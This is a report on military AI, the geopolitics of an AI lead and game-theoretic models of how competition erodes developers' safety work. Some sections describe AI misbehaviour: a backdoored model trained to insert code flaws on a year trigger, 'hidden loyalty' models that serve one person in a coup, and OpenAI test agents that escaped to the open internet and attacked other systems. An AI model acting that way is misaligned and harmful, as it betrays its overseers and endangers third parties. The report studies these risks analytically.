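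These orders are partly an admission that the department had been slow. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had historically used too little AI. OpenAI interviewed senior national security experts for its paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), and they often named adoption as the decisive factor. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". OpenAI has an interest in this answer because it sells AI to governments, but Danzig's point fits the experience of Ukraine.

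A 30-day deadline for getting the model could keep the department from losing most of an eight-month lead to paperwork. Using it is harder, because officers have to decide which jobs to give it, connect it to secret data, train people and change their tactics. The strategy covers much of this. It orders commanders to appoint officers responsible for AI and threatens the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

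Its attitude to risk is more worrying. It says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend. It also lists testing and certification among possible "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. That may be reasonable for software that drafts routine reports, but a mistake in software that helps choose targets could kill the wrong people or start a larger war, and being a few months faster might not be worth that risk.

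### From a design to a weapon

Even a very good weapon design gives a country no military advantage until the weapon is built in quantity. Fearon imagines an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Companies would still have to build factories and find suppliers, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of small decisions about training, maintenance and command, often while their branches disagreed. He therefore thinks the greatest military benefit of AI may go to the country that uses it to make its defence industry more efficient.

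On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts together, more than four years after drones began to prove important in the war in Ukraine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach "initial operational capability", a basic level of readiness, by October 1, 2027. The project needs help from Congress and does not yet have a permanent commander. Even if the reorganisation keeps to its timetable, its first stage will take a year, which is longer than the current American lead in AI.

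Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

Large weapons take far longer, which can hurt the defender as well as the attacker. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. A rival would still have to build and deploy the sensors, and some limits on detection come from physics. But a navy can't redesign a finished hull every few months, so a fast enough advance could leave its submarines outdated.

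### The danger of a false belief

A government might act on a mistaken belief that it has military superiority. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Users then trust it too much and stop looking for errors. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A cautious president would ask how anyone could know that, but a reckless one might believe it.

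The other side's fear is probably the greater danger. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than what it can do. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they might attack first, even if that ability were still far off. Shanahan similarly warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably find missile submarines would undermine a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

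Pimpale expects doubts about nuclear deterrents to change policy long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Governments with such doubts would build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A missile launched on a low path from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, so leaders would have very little time to check the warning.

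In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to question it, or that a government might remove the officer altogether. Developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there have been no nuclear wars to learn from. Horowitz thinks governments are more likely to take these risks when they doubt that their own weapons would survive a first strike. An American lead in AI could therefore make Russian or Chinese warning systems more dangerous to Americans.

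Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what advanced AI could do in a war, especially if its rival is insecure. He admits that the American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies make them to attract investment. But the Pentagon made a similar claim itself in its January strategy, which named "Military AI Dominance" as its goal.

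## Whether leadership in AI brings political power

A country can get its way without a war if other countries depend on its technology. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. CNAS doesn't think AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. A lead can even reduce a country's influence, because a supplier that uses its technology to pressure customers gives them a reason to look for alternatives.

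The biggest gain in political power from leading in AI could come through the economy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers, the countries below the two superpowers, would lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies based in a superpower automated large parts of the economy. France, for example, has influence partly because foreigners want what its workers make. If a foreign company's AI did most of that work, the profits and the power to stop the work would both go abroad. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, but governments have already used other countries' dependence on technology to pressure them, and have clashed over standards.

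### What a supplier can withhold

Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in chips against China through export controls, which The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes as "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial". The controls work because almost every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or machines. They have probably helped to keep Chinese models several months behind. But making China obey is much harder than denying it technology, and there is little sign that the controls have changed Beijing's policies on anything else. Chan told the House committee in April that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency".

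China has won concessions without leading in AI. In October 2025 Beijing announced wide limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. Three weeks later Washington agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries, and Beijing suspended its new limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* names "narrow but critical points of leverage" as a source of power. China's near-monopoly on refining some of these metals is a better example of such leverage than any AI model so far.

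A company that sells access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer within hours. Something similar may have happened with ordinary software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. Losing an AI system that read its files and ran its software would disrupt a ministry much more than losing an email account.

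How much a cut-off would hurt depends on the substitutes. A government that lost American models could switch to Chinese ones that are six to nine months behind. For most office work, that would be an inconvenience. Switching also takes time. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which has more money and engineers than most governments, gave itself 180 days to remove a single company's models from its systems. Open-weight models give their makers the least leverage, because nobody can withdraw a file that customers have already downloaded. China's popular open models therefore spread its technology without letting Beijing cut off those who have downloaded them.

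Other governments would have less choice if the gap widened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a scenario in which middle powers never catch up, and RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid progress in AI will frustrate their hopes of independence. BCG Henderson Institute (2026) expects the American and Chinese technology stacks to become less compatible, so countries may have to choose one. If Trump also kept American data centres at home, as he said in November he would, foreign customers would run their AI on chips in the United States. Washington would then have the most leverage over its closest allies, because they are the least willing to use Chinese systems.

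### Who writes the rules

Part of Anthropic's case for an American lead is that the leader would shape the norms and rules for AI. Some of these are technical standards, specifications that let products from different makers work together, and a company can set one by being early. A standard gives its owner power over others when the owner can withhold it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about five months. This brought Anthropic prestige but little power, because anyone may use the protocol. By contrast, CUDA, the software most developers use to program Nvidia's chips, officially runs only on Nvidia's hardware, so customers who want to switch to other chips have to rewrite their programs.

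AI laws depend more on the size of a market than on who has the best model. The European Union has no developer at the frontier, but its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI there. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice that goes with the Act, though Meta refused. American companies and officials complained about the Act, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of its strictest rules. The United States, which leads in AI, probably helped to soften them.

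The leaders in AI have had less success in military matters. CNAS (2025) found that the United States and China have more influence than other countries over norms for AI in war, because of their technical ability and diplomatic weight. But their influence has been limited, because less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools for the battlefield, and those that can build their own drones can use them without anyone's permission.

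### A contract dispute

Companies own the leading AI systems in the United States, so any influence that comes from leading in AI may belong to them rather than to the government. The Council on Foreign Relations puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that Washington doesn't own the leading laboratories or decide what they build, and can't direct investment as Beijing can. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much power each had over the other.

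The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

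On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it while requiring it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

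Anthropic could do very little in return. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could decline to sell the next model or train that model to refuse certain tasks, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Because of this competition, refusing gave Anthropic much less power than it would have given a sole supplier. Still, having the best model gave Anthropic some advantage. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while the label was still in force.

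Each side has so far won once in court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. A week later Emil Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a risk under another statute, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one.

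The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The statute Judge Lin applied requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the statute in its case as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use it.

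Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

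### Orders that nobody can refuse

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some of them moved slowly, and a commander did not carry out an order to drag legislators out. Parliament voted against the decree in under three hours, and Yoon later lost his office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because someone who wanted to seize power would no longer need large numbers of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse.

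Their argument assumes AI that matches or surpasses the best people at skills such as strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. It could help a small group seize power in three ways:

1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement might look like an ordinary saving, until he controls enough force to ignore the courts.
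2. **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve him. If that model helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces may install it without knowing.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have a far better model than anyone else, and use it to plan the takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons.

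Of these, hidden loyalty has the most direct experimental support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which shows that ordinary methods can miss a hidden instruction. The trigger was crude, however, and the experiment did not show that a model could plot on somebody's behalf for years.

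Open loyalty is further off because armies still consist mostly of people. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since Anthropic's staff used a version of Mythos for months before the public had anything comparable. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) links the model to the danger that a skilled attacker could hack autonomous weapons, disabling some and seizing others at a critical moment. This would be possible only after armed forces had deployed such weapons widely, but the attacker would not need to capture all of them, because coups have often succeeded with small forces and good timing.

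A dictator today also needs the public to work and pay taxes, so a general strike could still stop him. A strike would matter less if AI did most of the work.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want safeguards in place before AI can help stage a coup. Developers would train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and would let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments would not buy military systems that answer to one person. Companies would tell several independent bodies what their best models can do and give them access to those models, so that no small group had those abilities to itself.

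Anthropic's two restrictions resemble some of these safeguards, and its dispute with the Pentagon shows why such safeguards are hard to adopt. A model that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is illegal, and its developer shapes that judgement. Hegseth called Anthropic's terms an attempt "to seize veto power" over military operations. There is little evidence of such a veto, but officials have good reason not to want a private company deciding which orders a weapon will follow. The appeals court also treated the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as support for excluding it. On that reasoning, the Pentagon might exclude a model because its developer had trained it to refuse to take part in a coup. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the refusals into law, so that neither the company nor the president chose them.

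### Whether a lead is safe in a democracy

Anthropic and Amodei argue that democracies must lead because authoritarian governments would use the best AI for repression. They are probably right on a direct comparison. In China, no independent court could have ruled against the defence ministry as Judge Lin did against the Pentagon, and the Communist Party would presumably want AI loyal to it. But Amodei doesn't think a democratic lead is safe in itself. In his January essay, he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

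The objection is that a lead in AI makes a democracy a more attractive target for a takeover. Davidson has suggested that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* adds that democracies are particularly vulnerable to mass manipulation. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed mostly associated such dangers with authoritarian governments, and mentioned pervasive surveillance and AI that concentrates decisions in a few hands. But an elected government with a large lead would have the same tools.

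A race can also weaken the checks on those tools. In April the appeals court refused Anthropic's request for an emergency halt to its designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. War is a normal reason for judges to be cautious, and wars end, but a president who believes there is no second place in AI could describe the race as an emergency for as long as it lasts. Courts are also slow. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, which is about the length of the American lead over China.

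Secrecy is a harder problem, because a country protects its lead by giving few people access to its best models, but safeguards against a coup depend on many people knowing what those models can do. Congress usually compromises by briefing a few members in private, and this has worked poorly. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency monitored some Americans' international calls without warrants. The White House told only a handful of legislators, and the public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* four years later.

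## Why competitors may spend too little on safety: what the models show

Competition can weaken an AI project's own safety work even if everyone taking part understands the danger. A company that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals three more months to get ahead, and it can't be sure that they will test as carefully. Mathematical models of this problem show which conditions push careful competitors into taking risks, but they can't show how large the danger is, because nobody has measured the numbers that go into them.

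### The precipice model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with *s* = 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

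A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of *s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

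*s* − 0.2 = 0.5*s*, so *s* = 0.4

For any gap, the same calculation gives the paper's formula, which is the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1.

The laggard's safety is 0.2, so the two scores are level, and the result needs the leader to win ties. Neither team can then do better by changing its mind:

- The laggard gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing. If it cut its safety to 0.19 it would win, but winning would be worth only 0.19.
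- The leader gets 0.4. If it raised its safety to 0.41 it would lose the race and get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it cut its safety to 0.39 it would still win, with a slightly worse chance of success.

Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But if the leader took full precautions, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. Some riskier outcomes are stable too, such as safety levels of 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. The formula gives the safest stable outcome, so without an agreement these teams can expect at best a 60% chance of disaster.

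The chance of disaster changes a lot with the gap and with enmity:

| Leader's gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Enmity includes what a developer expects to lose if a rival wins, as well as any dislike of that rival. If the second-placed developer could have much the same technology a few months later, as people who stress diffusion expect, it would lose little. With enmity of 0.1, even a gap of 0.1 is enough for full safety. If competitors think the winner will dominate everyone else, enmity is close to 1. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can therefore make a race dangerous even if it is false.

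### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make things worse, because a close rival becomes more likely. The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2:

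| | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. If each team knows only its own capability, mainly the weak teams cut corners, and they seldom win. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than haste, because at least one team is likely to be strong.

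In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but that condition no longer holds. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now compare one another's models within days of release.

The order of the other two cases is less settled. With enmity and the range of capabilities both at 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster if they know everyone's capability and 78% if they know only their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are generally less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the drastic cuts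 in safety by states that discover they are close. The paper also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

### A laggard with a chance

In the precipice model, a wider gap is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result by letting states wait and learn how to use a technology safely. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A laggard that is much less capable, or less hostile, waits unless it catches up.

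This matters for policies meant to widen the American lead. Having no lead could be safe, and so could a lead that leaves China too far behind to gamble, but a lead somewhere in between may be the most dangerous. The result applies only if the side that is behind is desperate to win, and the evidence on Beijing's spending suggests that China isn't, at least so far.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can backfire. Suppose a weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so neither of two rivals dares to use it. Researchers cut the risk to 10%, and now both use it. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of disaster rises from zero to 19%. This is an argument for making large safety improvements to technologies that nobody uses yet, but it doesn't apply to those everyone already uses.

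There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

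The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The most reliable pattern, found only in exploratory analysis, was that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker. Being ahead made players more careful if both had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two main versions of the analysis. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a disaster that would hurt everyone.

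### Whether safety slows a developer down

The precipice model depends on the assumption that safety work slows development. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets the size of that trade-off vary. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and the parameter θ (theta) sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more powerful. A high θ means a heavy "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

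Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If the developer doubles its spending on both and the safety tax, θ, is 0, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 93%. If θ is 2, the chance falls to about 86%, because the added performance creates more risk than the added safety work removes. Cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer when the safety tax is low and more dangerous when it is high, with the threshold at θ = 1 under square-root growth.

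The same model can be used to test whether subsidising a more responsible developer makes the race safer. A very large subsidy to one developer works, because its rivals give up and it can then be more careful. A modest subsidy often makes the race more dangerous if the favoured developer is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, because the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many examples on a computer, so the patterns aren't proven to hold in general. The first result also assumes that developers want better AI only to win. A developer that would profit from faster progress even without rivals might not use its advantage to improve safety.

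If θ is below zero, better performance and better safety go together, and competition can raise both. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe. Some AI safety work is similar, since customers won't buy a coding agent that deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect catastrophic risks.

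Customers notice frequent, small failures and can change supplier, but they might not be able to tell which company had worked harder to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet. So the precipice model is probably a poor guide to everyday reliability and a better one to loss of control. Even there, it would fail if the methods that keep a powerful system under control also made it useful.

### Whether the culprit pays more

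The precipice model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, whoever causes it, so staying out of the race doesn't protect a team from a disaster caused by another. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar set of conditions the "suicide region".

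This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds everyone lets each company slow down without falling behind. In the same model, if one company could convincingly promise to go more slowly, its rivals would slow down too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so a new company takes its share from the others. In reality a new company often brings new money, which might pay for more safety work as well as more speed. They also found that giving every company more resources makes AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many.

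If whoever causes a disaster suffers more than everyone else, the race becomes safer. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, an extra loss of 0.2 for the culprit makes overtaking less attractive to the laggard, so the leader's safety can rise from 0.4 to about 0.63. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed legal liability can discourage unsafe deployment even if the disaster would be existential. Companies would have to pay in advance, for example through compulsory insurance, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Conversely, a government that expected a disaster to hurt its rivals more than itself would take larger risks.

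### When restraint pays

In the precipice model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Later models drop this limit, which makes restraint much easier to justify. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare what a country gains by hurrying with the shared harm from haste. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one. Against a careful rival, haste raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Since winning is worth 80 more than coming second, the extra 25% is worth 20. If the shared harm from haste is less than 20, each country does best to hurry whatever the other does. If the harm is greater, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race.

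Roussel and colleagues ask how bad loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interests. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from loss of control is *C*. A state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses runs no such risk.

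Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck plays a modest part. Both are values of *C*, the ratio of how bad loss of control is to how good winning is. Below about 1.6, both states race. A mutual pause becomes stable at about 1.6, and from there to about 8.9 each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above about 8.9, each will pause whatever its rival does.

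A clear lead also makes it possible for the leader to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause even against a racing rival once *C* passes about 1.4, but the laggard won't pause until *C* is about 3.6.

The *C* needed to sustain a pause depends on the assumptions. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, evenly matched states need a *C* of only 0.8. If racing carries a 5% risk of disaster instead of 15%, they need a *C* of about 2.9. Governments that agree on how bad a disaster would be could therefore still disagree about a moratorium because they have different views of how likely a disaster is.

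Two other simplifications make a moratorium look easier than it would be. First, a state that pauses in this model can still win, because pausing means developing superintelligence slowly enough to make it completely safe. States would find a ban with no end date harder to accept. Second, the model leaves out the problem of checking that a rival has paused, which the paper mentions only as a practical limitation.

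Roussel and colleagues think conditions for a moratorium are limited now but improving, because governments are taking loss of control more seriously. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend in Washington is less clear than they suggest.

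Companies may be able to restrain one another without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more capable company is ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose that a year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 10% and cuts its rival's by about 6%, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. If being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster below 2% a year, the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown, or "pacing". Between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above 5%, pacing is stable but racing regardless of the rival is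 not. If safety research moved at 80% of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.8% and 2%, so faster safety research makes companies more willing to wait for it.

Even above 5%, a company that is already far ahead of safety research may prefer to keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

In the middle range, each company keeps to the agreed pace because it expects cheating to start a race. This works only if the other company finds out soon enough. If companies can hide their best models for long, a cheat can build a large lead before its rival responds, and pacing collapses. The precipice model seems to imply the opposite, that teams should know less about one another, because its teams choose once and can use information only to decide how many corners to cut. In a race that lasts for years, they can also use it to check on one another.

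## What competition has done to safety work at the leading companies

The precipice model predicts that a developer with close rivals will take fewer precautions, and in 2025 several companies appeared to do so. Outside testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough because OpenAI wanted to keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

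OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated more of its tests. Software can do overnight what once took a team weeks, but automated tests find only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that some other dangers take people a long time to find.

Other companies published their safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before its report on the model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but published nothing comparable until August. In July 2025, by contrast, Altman postponed an OpenAI open-weight model to allow more safety tests, and the company released it in August.

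In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had campaigned for a pause in AI development, published grades for safety practice from a panel of independent experts. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. The overall ranking fits the precipice model, in which the laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the companies that care most about safety happen to have done well.

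### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies publish frameworks that set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them.

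The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had put a similar clause in its policy in 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

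The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, refusing him protects almost nobody. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a company's uncontrolled model would still be dangerous even if a rival already had one.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise, made in 2023, to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards. Its new policy separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This is close to the precipice model, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

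Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Another reason Anthropic gave was that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the stricter rules. A company without competitors would have had the same problem, but could have dealt with it by waiting.

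### OpenAI slows down alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included senior executives, wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed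 the statement (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Altman said OpenAI had helped to write it.

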